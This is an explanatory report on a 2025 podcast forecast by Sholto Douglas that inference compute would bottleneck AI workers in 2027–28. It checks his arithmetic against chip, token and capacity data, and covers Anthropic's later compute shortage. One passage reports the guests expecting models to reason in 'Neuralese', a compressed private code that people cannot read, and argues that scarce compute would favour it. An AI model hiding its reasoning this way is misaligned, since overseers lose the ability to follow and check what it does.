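# Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken on inference compute as a bottleneck for AI workers

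## What was said in the May 2025 interview

An AI model needs computing power both to be trained and to be used. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and the chips and running time available for it are inference compute. If AI systems learn to do whole jobs, the number of jobs they can do at once will depend on how much inference compute exists. If it were scarce, there would be too few machines to run as many copies as people wanted, even though the models could do the work.

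In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said on a podcast that a shortage of inference compute for AI workers was highly likely in 2027 and 2028. He was improvising, and the exchange took about four minutes.

The Dwarkesh Podcast released the episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, which runs for two hours and 24 minutes, on 22 May 2025. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, interviews AI researchers at length and considers both guests, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, friends. Douglas was working on scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. Bricken works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to establish from a model's internals how it reaches its answers.

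Douglas had worked on inference as an engineer. When he and Bricken first appeared on the show in 2024, in *How LLMs actually think*, Patel introduced him by citing the researcher Noam Brown, who ranked Douglas among the most important people behind the success of Gemini, Google's AI model. A later interview, *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth*, has a chapter on his building Gemini's inference stack, the system that runs the model for its users. He is also second author of *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind book that explains how to spread a model over many chips and estimate how fast it will then run.

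### Inference, tokens and chip time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of one. It processes the whole prompt in a single pass, which also produces the first token of the answer, then writes the rest one at a time because each token depends on those before it. An AI worker would be one running copy of a model, doing a job a person would otherwise do. Every token it read, and every token it wrote in its reasoning or finished output, would take some chip time.

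Copying an AI worker's model file costs almost nothing, but running the copies costs money. Chips reduce that cost considerably by working on many requests together. According to imec's *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian chip research centre, a chip adds one new token to every request in the batch at each step. But each request has its own stored record of the text so far, which takes up memory and which the chip must reread as it goes. Moving this data almost always limits speed more than the arithmetic does. The tenth worker on a chip is therefore much cheaper than the first, but it still uses memory and time, and the chip eventually runs out of both.

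The same hardware can also run either many slow workers or fewer fast ones. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) considers a thousand specialised inference chips of a kind that might exist in 2027. They could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The head counts in the interview therefore depend partly on how fast each worker is assumed to run.

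### Patel's premise

At 01:18:55, Patel turns to the future his guests had been describing, in which, within a year or two, AI agents do real jobs on a computer and have automated large parts of software engineering. He says that such models would be extremely valuable and that using them would take compute, and he asks how much compute there would be.

Patel measures computing power in H100 equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. He says the world has 10 million of these and will have 100 million by 2028. By some estimates, he adds, an H100 matches the human brain in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a skilled person's mental work, used its hardware as efficiently as people use their brains, each chip could run one AGI, so there would be 10 million AGIs in 2025 and 100 million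 in 2028. People would presumably want more. But AI compute was growing by a factor of 2.25 or 2.5 a year, and he says that in about 2028 it would run into limits on the production of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. New factories take years to build. He asks whether people are underrating how big a bottleneck inference would be in that world.

Douglas responds by asking how far TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could raise its output for AI. He guesses that AI chips take about 5% of the supply chain at the time, with Apple taking a huge share, and asks whether the 2028 figure assumes a rise to 20% or 30%. Patel replies that he took the number from AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and assumes AI chips will have saturated the available capacity by 2028.

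The number does come from there. Dean, whose forecast is a supplement to that scenario, has the world's stock growing from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That is 2.25 times a year, from chips that improve by a factor of 1.35 and production that grows by a factor of 1.65. (Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts growth since 2022 higher, at about 3.3 times a year.)

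The assumption about saturation does not match Dean's forecast, in which AI chips use at most about 40% of TSMC's two most relevant production lines by 2027, up from at most 3% in 2023. Until then, the constraints are advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the fast memory itself. Wafers become the constraint only after 2027, when they slow annual growth in chip production from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25. Douglas's guess of 20% or 30% was more accurate than the answer he got.

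### Douglas's estimate and forecast

Douglas agrees that people underrate the inference bottleneck "to some degree". He tells Patel that AI will not instantly double the world's population in 2028, though "you maybe get tens of millions of geniuses in a data center". He says a lot depends on how smart the models are and how efficiently they think.

Douglas then tries to check the idea that one H100 equals one brain, this time by counting tokens. He says an H100 could probably run a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at about 1,000 tokens a second. He starts to ask how fast people talk, and Patel mentions a paper that he remembers as saying people think at 10 tokens a second. Douglas has not seen the paper but assumes the figure is right, and calculates that one H100 equals 100 humans. Both say this holds only if a model's tokens are worth as much as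 a person's.

The paper is evidently *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which gives a figure of 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. The paper's simplest example is a typist who manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, with each character carrying about one bit because English is so predictable. Patel also recalls people who fly over France for 45 minutes and remember everything, at a rate that he says matches the 10 tokens "exactly". In the paper, an artist draws a city after a 45-minute helicopter ride. Zheng and Meister generously assume that he got 1,000 buildings right, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, which gives about 4 bits a second. The factor of 100 in Douglas's calculation therefore depends on Patel having misremembered bits as tokens.

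Douglas then tells Patel to multiply the 100 million H100s by 100, and remarks that the numbers are getting "pretty substantial". The product, which he does not state, is 10 billion. That is more than the number of people alive and at least a hundred times the "tens of millions" he had mentioned a minute before. If the larger figure were right, the world's working population would more than double, which he had said would not happen. He may have meant the smaller figure as his expectation, allowing for models that have more than 100 billion parameters or that think at length before acting, but he never reconciles the two figures.

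The forecast comes directly afterwards: "it's highly likely we get dramatically inference bottlenecked in 2027 and 2028". It reads more like the judgement of someone who had worked on inference and expected demand for capable agents to exceed any supply foreseeable at the time. It does not follow from the multiplication, which if anything suggests that compute would be plentiful.

Douglas does not say what would count as "dramatically". Any one of high prices, rationed access or a backlog of chip orders could qualify. Patel had asked about a world in which agents already do real jobs, so strictly speaking, Douglas's forecast is that chips will run short if AI workers arrive on schedule. He thought they probably would, so he may have seen little need to state the condition.

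He also hedges, telling Patel that the models themselves will be "somewhat compute bottlenecked", but that these are "relatively short-term changes in timelines of progress". He expects chipmakers to end a shortage eventually by producing as many semiconductors as they can, after some lag. The lag depends on how strongly people believe in AGI over the next two years, while they are deciding how many factories to build. For a factory to help in 2028, someone must commit the money well before the shortage is visible. Much also depends on whether Taiwan is still producing the chips.

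The podcast's title for this chapter, "Inference compute will bottleneck AGI", is stronger than anything Douglas said. It omits his dates and his "highly likely", and it could be read to mean that a lack of chips will prevent AGI. Douglas was mainly concerned with how many copies could run once the capability existed, and he expected only a temporary effect on the pace of progress.

### Bricken on the cost of tokens

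Douglas alone makes this forecast. Although the episode carries both men's names, Bricken does not speak in this passage. His remarks on inference come before and after it.

Just beforehand, Patel had asked whether future models would reason in "Neuralese", a dense private code, instead of human language. Bricken thought it somewhat likely, "if only because inference is expensive". Because every token costs money, there is an incentive to limit a model's thinking to what the answer requires and to compress it. Douglas saw pressure to keep reasoning readable while agents work alongside people, who need to understand them, but expected that pressure to reverse once agents work mostly with one another. On this view, a shortage of chips would limit the number of AI workers and also favour reasoning that people cannot read.

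Late in the episode, Patel asks whether the heavy use of inference in reinforcement learning counts against building larger models. A model has to generate its attempts before anything can grade them, and a larger model makes each attempt more expensive. Bricken replies that there "aren't infinite shortcuts", and that AGI will need a bigger model and developers will have to pay for more inference to run it. Earlier he had compared a two-trillion-parameter model with the human brain's 30 to 300 trillion synapses and judged that AI models were probably still smaller than the brain.

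This fits poorly with Douglas's calculation, which assumed a model of 100 billion parameters. A bigger model takes more chip time per token, so if Bricken is right, each chip supports fewer workers. Douglas only partly agreed with him. He told Patel that a model of 100 trillion parameters would be "super slow" and that its advantage in learning would not be worth the cost. He preferred to look for the best size for a given set of tasks.

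Bricken also predicted to Patel that people would soon launch a hundred agents at a time, and that the bottleneck might then be humans verifying the agents' work. He complained about tooling too, saying he often could not simply set Anthropic's model Claude to work because the job needed its own chip or careful limits on what the model could access. If problems like these limit agents before compute does, companies could have spare compute and still get less work from their agents than they want.

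### Advice to countries

Douglas returns to compute at 01:56:15, when the talk turns to how governments should prepare. He feels "almost guaranteed" to see a future with a drop-in white-collar worker, an AI that an employer could put into an office job like a new hire. He tells Patel that this is very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined" within five. Two years from the interview is May 2027, inside the period for which he forecast the bottleneck, and the two predictions are linked because demand for these AI workers would cause the compute shortage. Both guests think office work would be automated even if research on better algorithms stalled, since companies could gather training data one job at a time and the salaries at stake would easily justify the expense.

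In that case, Douglas says, compute becomes "the most valuable resource in the world", and a country's GDP depends heavily on how much compute its organisations can deploy. Patel had asked about countries such as India, Nigeria and Australia, which have no frontier models. Douglas advises them to secure a guaranteed amount of compute and to invest early in data centres, provided local companies are allowed to use them. Using the compute for inference would be enough, without training any models, because he thinks the economic value lies in inference. He also recommends investing across the AI industry, including in robotics and the supply chain, and adopting policies to stop those who already own capital from gaining a permanent lead.

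Patel objects that a rich individual could do most of this. Douglas concedes that, but says that if he ran a country he would still put a dramatic share of its resources into compute, because it would widen the country's options in most of the futures he can imagine. This argument is more cautious than the forecast, and would hold up reasonably well even if the shortage were mild.

He adds that compute depends on energy. Bricken cites forecasts by the chip analyst Dylan Patel and puts the American shortfall at about 34 gigawatts. Douglas says power is flat in the United States and rising steeply in China, and suggests covering parts of the desert with solar panels. He and his host had not mentioned electricity in the four minutes on inference, where the only physical limits they discussed were wafers and the factories that process them.

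## Testing the arithmetic: how many workers can a chip run?

The two methods of converting chips to workers in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview give results that differ by a factor of 100. Patel equates one H100 with one brain, which gives 100 million workers in 2028, while Douglas counts tokens, which gives 10 billion.

A shortage is easy to imagine with capacity for 100 million AI workers. With capacity for 10 billion, it would make sense only if an AI worker needed far more tokens than a person doing the same job.

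### Matching a chip to a brain

Patel did not name the brain estimates he had in mind. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he relies on most estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what a brain can do. It suggests that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough. The other methods scale up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, derive an upper limit from the brain's energy budget, or work from the amount of information that moves around inside it. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

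Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, and uses that speed to define an H100 equivalent. NVIDIA lists twice that speed, assuming half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. At Carlsmith's central figure, one chip therefore matches about two brains, which is close enough to Patel's figure of one.

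The range of estimates matters more than the central figure. If a brain's work takes 10¹³ FLOP/s, 100 million chips match 20 billion brains. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s they match 200 million, and at 10¹⁷ only 2 million. Both answers from the interview fall between 2 million and 20 billion, so the brain comparison cannot show which is closer to the truth.

Carlsmith also warns against using his figures this way. They are estimates of how much arithmetic would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create. A computer would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it. He notes that arithmetic is often not what limits AI programs.

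### Human speed in bits and tokens

Correcting Patel's slip means converting Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second into tokens. A token is about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. At one bit per character, it carries about four bits, so 10 bits a second is 2.5 tokens a second. Counting words for the typist in Zheng and Meister's paper gives nearly the same rate, since 120 words a minute is 2.7 tokens a second.

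The correction makes a shortage look less likely. At 2.5 tokens a second per person, an H100 equals 400 people instead of 100, and 100 million chips equal 40 billion people.

Other measures of human speed give different numbers but don't change the conclusion much. Zheng and Meister use 160 words a minute for comfortable narration, which is about 3.6 tokens a second, or 280 people per chip. They put reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, or 7 to 11 tokens, so Patel's figure of 10 would have been fair for reading. Dean assumes that people think at 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens, which gives 75 people per chip and still makes 7.5 billion workers.

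A bigger problem is that these rates leave out most of what a person's brain is doing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the 10 bits a second cover only information that changes the outcome of a task. For a typist, that includes which keys they press, but not how hard they press them or any thinking that doesn't affect the text.

An AI worker's token count also includes the files it reads, the drafts it throws away and its private reasoning, which OpenAI bills as output although the user never sees it. Comparing that total with a typist's keystrokes means comparing all of the machine's work with only the visible part of the person's. Zheng and Meister estimate that the human senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times what shows up in behaviour. With a gap that large, the estimate of how many workers a chip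 can run depends heavily on what one counts.

### 1,000 tokens a second on an H100

Douglas's other input was a chip that runs a model with 100 billion parameters at 1,000 tokens a second. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes about 200 billion operations. At its rated speed, an H100 could process nearly 10,000 tokens a second, so running at Douglas's figure would use only about a tenth of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

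Memory is a tighter constraint. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 100 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80. Two chips could hold it with 60 gigabytes to spare, so the 1,000 tokens a second must be the average per chip in a group.

To write one token, each chip in the pair must read its half of the model from memory. At NVIDIA's stated reading speed of 3.35 terabytes a second, this takes about 15 milliseconds. A single user would get 67 tokens a second from the pair, or 33 per chip, a thirtieth of what Douglas assumed. But once a chip has read the parameters, it can use them for many requests before reading them again. With 30 requests running together, each step takes hardly any longer, and the pair writes about 2,000 tokens a second.

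This is why serving many users at once makes such a difference. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, says that each token can cost a thousand times more without it. He calculates that a chip needs about 300 requests at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need more. One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek needs about 2,400 because it uses only an eighth of its specialised sections at a time.

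Long contexts undo much of this gain, because each request needs its own record of the text so far. Suppose the record takes 100 kilobytes per token of context, a round number for illustration. With 12,500 tokens of context per request, the pair's spare memory holds 48 requests. Reading everything in memory then takes 24 milliseconds a step, and the pair still produces about 1,000 tokens a second per chip. With 100,000 tokens of context, only six requests fit, and the rate falls to about 125 tokens a second per chip.

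Douglas's 1,000 tokens a second is therefore reasonable for short conversations but probably too high for an agent that has spent hours reading code. Pope makes the same point about memory, saying that once a chip is at its balance point, doubling the context can halve the share of its arithmetic capacity that is used. He adds that newer designs, in which the model uses only part of the earlier text, lose much less.

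Counting the 100 million chips in H100 equivalents adds further uncertainty, because that unit measures only arithmetic performance. A newer chip that counts as two H100s might generate more or less than twice as many tokens, depending on its memory. Epoch AI's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) compares chips on memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic.

These figures also explain the hundredfold gap between the two conversions. A 100-billion-parameter model writing 10 tokens a second performs 2 × 10¹² operations a second, about a thousandth of what an H100 can do. Patel's first method gave each worker a whole chip's arithmetic, while Douglas gave each worker a thousandth of it. But Douglas's chip ran at a tenth of its rated speed, which reduces the difference from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. If throughput falls in proportion to size, the two methods would agree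 for a model 100 times larger, with 10 trillion parameters all in use for every token. If AGI needs a bigger model, as Bricken thinks, Douglas's answer would move towards Patel's.

### The number of workers

A simple formula covers all of these cases:

workers = chips × share used for inference × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker

If 100 million chips all ran inference at 100 tokens a second each, and every worker used 300 tokens a second, the chips could run about 33 million workers. That is close to Douglas's "tens of millions of geniuses", but he gave no such inputs, and these are illustrative. The rate of 100 tokens a second per chip is in line with the long-context case above. A worker could use 300 tokens a second by running several lines of reasoning at once, which comes to about a million tokens an hour.

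The table keeps the 100 million chips and changes the rest.

| Case | Share on inference | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas's conversion | 100% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 billion |
| The same, at a typist's speed | 100% | 1,000 | 2.5 | 40 billion |
| Illustrative example | 100% | 100 | 300 | 33 million |
| Half the chips on other work | 50% | 100 | 300 | 17 million |
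| Short contexts | 100% | 1,000 | 300 | 333 million |
| Workers that use fewer tokens | 100% | 100 | 30 | 333 million |
| Model ten times larger, half the chips | 50% | 10 | 300 | 1.7 million |

The share of compute used for inference can hardly change the answer by more than a few times, unless developers put nearly everything into training. That share will certainly be below 100%, because companies also use AI chips for training, experiments and older kinds of software, and the developers of the best models hold only some of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a 2026 interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, covers two opposing trends: the leading developers are gaining control of more of the world's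 chips, but they are also moving compute from inference to training as AI gets closer to improving itself.

The token rates matter much more, since each could plausibly be off by a factor of ten. They also affect each other. In Dean's example of a thousand inference chips, described earlier, running the copies 30 times faster cuts total output by a factor of about 15. An employer who wants faster workers therefore uses more tokens per worker and gets fewer from each chip. Reading also complicates the estimate, because a chip processes a prompt much faster than it writes an answer. Epoch AI models the two separately when estimating the world's token capacity.

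Dean's own forecast is far above Douglas's. He predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. That is as much thinking as 50 million people do at normal speed. He assumes specialised inference chips and large improvements in algorithms. On the same assumptions, Patel's 100 million chips would support a very large workforce.

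Working hours are another reason the head count understates the supply. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If the 33 million AI workers in the example never stopped, they would work about as many hours as 140 million full-time employees. The gain would be smaller if customers wanted them mainly during office hours, since chips in short supply at noon could be idle at night. An hour of an AI worker's time may also be worth more or less than an hour of a person's, and the formula doesn't account for this.

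### Tokens per hour in Anthropic's experiments

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 show roughly what a working AI uses. In the first, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 research how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They worked a total of 800 hours over five days and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour per copy.

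Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million tokens written and $5 per million read. If the whole $22 had gone on writing, it would have bought about 900,000 tokens an hour, or 250 a second, which is the most each researcher could have written. Its total use could have been higher, because the same money would have bought about 4.5 million tokens of reading, and more at the discount that developers usually give for text the model has recently processed.

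The $22 also covered model training. Wen and colleagues describe the cost as "compute and API calls", and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, says it covers "tokens and model training expenses". Neither source gives a token count or breaks down the cost. The AI researchers repeatedly trained small models to test their ideas, so they probably wrote well under 900,000 tokens an hour.

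A second experiment, from August 2026, gives a cleaner figure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of small models. They estimated that inference alone cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. If Opus 4.8 cost the same per token as Opus 4.6, $4 would buy 160,000 tokens of writing, or 44 a second over the hour. Split evenly, it would buy 80,000 tokens of writing and 400,000 of reading.

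These researchers therefore wrote at most about four times as fast as Patel's 10 tokens a second and about 18 times as fast as the typist. AI workers seem to use more tokens than people, but not enough to reduce the estimate from 10 billion workers to tens of millions. It would fall that far only if chips also produced far fewer than 1,000 tokens a second each. At 100 tokens a second per chip, the formula gives about 225 million researchers like those in the second experiment, or 40 million if each writes at the 250 tokens a second that the first experiment's whole budget could have bought.

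Prices allow a rough check without counting tokens. Pope uses $2 an hour as the price of renting a chip. If Anthropic does not sell inference at a loss, $4 covers at most two hours of chip time, so 100 million such chips could run at least 50 million of these researchers. The true number would be higher, since Anthropic presumably makes a profit.

These AI researchers also did more than a person would have in the same time, at least on problems with a clear score. In the first experiment, two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's results and the best the strong model could do. The nine copies of Claude closed 97% in five days. But Anthropic had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and when it tried one of the resulting methods on a model of its own, the improvement was not statistically significant. The copies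 worked for about three-quarters of the 1,080 hours that nine of them could have worked in five days.

The AI researchers also needed chips for training. In the second experiment, each attempt included about 30 minutes of training on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Each team of five made roughly 150 attempts in up to 48 hours, so each researcher used about 15 hours of chip time for training, equivalent to nearly a third of a chip running the whole time. Generating each researcher's text at 100 tokens a second per chip would take a little under half a chip more. At those rates, 100 million chips would support about 130 million such researchers, with around 40% of the chips running their experiments.

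## Estimates and observations of compute supply and demand

In May 2026 Epoch AI replaced the round numbers in calculations like these with a detailed estimate of how much text Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all ran one AI model. The chips were the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch chose Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, because it was the most capable model whose weights anyone could download. Kimi has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

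Nvidia links these chips in racks of 72. Epoch AI assumes that a rack can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets its speed. A request with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write needs about 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's arithmetic. Moving data takes 869 milliseconds per batch of requests, mainly to reload the model for each token, plus half a millisecond per request. Adding requests to the batch therefore raises output until the batch has about 870. When each request has 25,000 tokens to read, output stops rising at about 130 requests.

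Real racks are slower than their rated speeds suggest. Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version with apparently the same design, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. The adjustment cut the short-context estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

Together, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of context, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. They amount to about 8 million H100 equivalents, so each equivalent generates roughly 2,500, 750 and 60 tokens a second at those context lengths. Douglas's figure of 1,000 tokens a second was about 16 times too high at 128,000 tokens of context, even though Kimi uses a third as many parameters per token as the model he had in mind. Epoch AI estimates that the average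 coding agent request is around 25,000 tokens, but that coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand.

### Token use at Apple, Meta and elsewhere

Existing traffic was well within this capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers process about 5 billion tokens a second, four times Google's traffic. Most of these are tokens that models read rather than write. If models read 25 tokens for each one they write, they would write about 190 million a second worldwide, or about 3% of the 6 billion that the Nvidia chips could write at that context length.

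Heavy users of coding agents need far more tokens per person. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At Kimi's prices, $300 buys about 25 million output tokens, or 290 a second over 24 hours. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day, or 12 a second. The table shows how many people the Nvidia chips could serve at each rate.

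| Context per request | Output tokens per second | People served at the Apple rate | People served at the Meta rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 69 million | 1.7 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 21 million | 520 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 1.7 million | 43 million |

The 1.7 million is small compared with the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, but it probably exaggerates the problem, because Apple's $300 is a ceiling and many engineers may spend much less. Epoch AI calculated the 25 million tokens for requests with 25,000 tokens of context, and the same money would buy fewer output tokens if each request had 128,000. The Meta figure could understate demand, because its average includes employees who may hardly use coding agents.

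About 47% of developers used AI daily in mid-2025. Epoch AI calculates that if all of them worldwide used it as intensively as Meta's or Apple's staff, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could supply that with short or medium contexts, but with long contexts they could supply only an eighth of the upper figure.

Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4 times a year, while both Google's traffic and the worldwide total have been growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. If demand starts at the 190 million tokens a second of actual traffic, it would overtake the medium-context capacity of these chips in early 2029. If it starts at the 4 billion that engineers might want, it would have done so in the spring of 2026. Counting the rest of the world's chips would delay both dates by up to ten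 months. The resulting range includes Douglas's 2027 and 2028, but also several other years.

Epoch AI has reservations about the comparison because it does not know how large the models behind the traffic are. A tenfold rise in tokens from small models needs much less hardware than the same rise from large ones. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi is considerably smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which costs 7.5 times as much per output token. A better small model can also free some chips by replacing a large one, but it makes new uses worth paying for. Epoch AI still thinks a compute crunch is probably near, particularly for agents with long contexts.

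Inference capacity for agents has since grown faster than assumed in the earlier model. A November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 over the year, while computing power alone grew by a factor of 2.6. Newer chips have improved more in memory and connections than in arithmetic speed. Tenfold growth in demand would still outpace supply, but the gap would widen more slowly.

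### Are there going to be 100 million chips?

Dean's forecast, on which Patel's figure of 100 million is based, implies a stock of about 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which was close to the actual figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by then. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, because data centres take months to install new chips. These estimates come from company accounts and analysts' reports. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most ranges for individual chips is about twice the low end.

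The stock must grow about 2.25 times a year, the same as Dean's rate, to get from 20 million to 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. Sales have outpaced that. The stock tripled in 2025, adding about 13 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, cumulative sales will pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027, and the chips will be running a few months later. Some signs of a slowdown have appeared, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Patel's premise about supply has held up well so far.

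Douglas's guess that AI took about 5% of the supply chain was too low for the most advanced production. The four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and TSMC makes around 90% of those wafers. TSMC also makes many older kinds of chip, so 5% may have been closer to AI's share of its total output. Either way, he was right that AI chips could take many more wafers from phones and other products. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes the AI boom as starting with this kind of slack, because chip factories can easily switch to new designs.

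Packaging and memory had no such slack. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so making more AI chips required more of both. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during the year, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000.

Memory is the most likely to have been the tightest limit on compute at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls it perhaps the most binding constraint of late 2025, and quotes an executive at the memory maker Micron who had not seen such a gap between supply and demand in 25 years. By March 2026, memory, data centres and wafers for TSMC's 3-nanometre process were all in short supply, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Dean had not expected wafers to become the constraint until after 2027, so Patel's worry about them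 was less premature than Dean's forecast implied. Electricity could also limit growth, since chips are useless without a grid connection, but there is more direct evidence that memory and wafers were already scarce. Because several components were short at once, more of any one would probably have helped only a little.

### Anthropic runs short

Anthropic, Douglas's employer, had one of the clearest shortages. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales extrapolated to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The figure rose by $6 billion in February alone, and Chiam and colleagues thought it would have risen more if Anthropic had had more compute. The company reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at quieter times.

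At Anthropic's Code with Claude conference that spring, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could grow 80-fold during the year. According to the New York Times report quoted in Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, he also attributed the company's need for more computing power to this growth. The figure looks like one quarter's growth extended over a year, since tripling four times gives a factor of 81. Epoch AI makes the same extrapolation from Anthropic's revenue and calls the pace almost certainly unsustainable. In earlier years the company had grown about tenfold, which was already exceptional.

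Anthropic then bought compute wherever it could. In April it expanded its deals with Amazon and Google by several gigawatts, to be delivered over a number of years, and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. It also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100 equivalents built by its rival xAI, and part of Colossus 2. The rental would cost up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Anthropic said the deal would let it double the five-hour limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for paying customers.

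Anthropic probably ended 2025 with a little over a million H100 equivalents, and it could add more than a quarter to that supply by taking over Colossus 1, which a competitor already had running. This required no new chips. Anthropic was short of compute because of how much it had ordered and how fast its customer base had grown, as well as limits on world production. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third.

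### Amodei's reasons for not buying more

Amodei is a useful test of Douglas's idea that the supply of chips would depend on belief in AGI, because he believes in it strongly but was still cautious about buying compute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said a company could fail if it bought compute for growth that came a year late. "Then you go bankrupt", he concluded, as quoted in Ma (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. The Decoder reports that he thought very powerful AI might arrive soon but was much less sure when it would earn money. An AI that could find cures for diseases would still have to wait for laboratory work, manufacturing and regulators.

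Suppose, for example, that a company with $10 billion in revenue expects tenfold growth and signs contracts for $80 billion of compute a year. If revenue grows only fivefold, it earns $50 billion and owes $80 billion. Buying too much compute could therefore bankrupt the company, which is a greater risk than losing some customers by buying too little.

Douglas's account therefore overlooks that people who are sure AGI is coming may still order too few chips if they are unsure when customers will pay for it, or if they would bear the whole loss from buying too early. Investors can reinforce this caution. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's restraint had pleased Wall Street, while OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares.

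A few weeks after the interview, Anthropic was rationing its customers' usage. Kim concludes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, increasingly looked right to have bought more compute, and that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating demand. This is a fair description of the spring, but it does not show that Amodei chose badly given what he knew in February, when annualised revenue was $14 billion and nobody could count on it tripling.

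Lenders have since taken on some of the risk that worried him. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with partial support from Google. Lenders were willing to lend but wary of Anthropic's credit. They charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on the portion without a guarantee, which also ranks last for repayment in a default.

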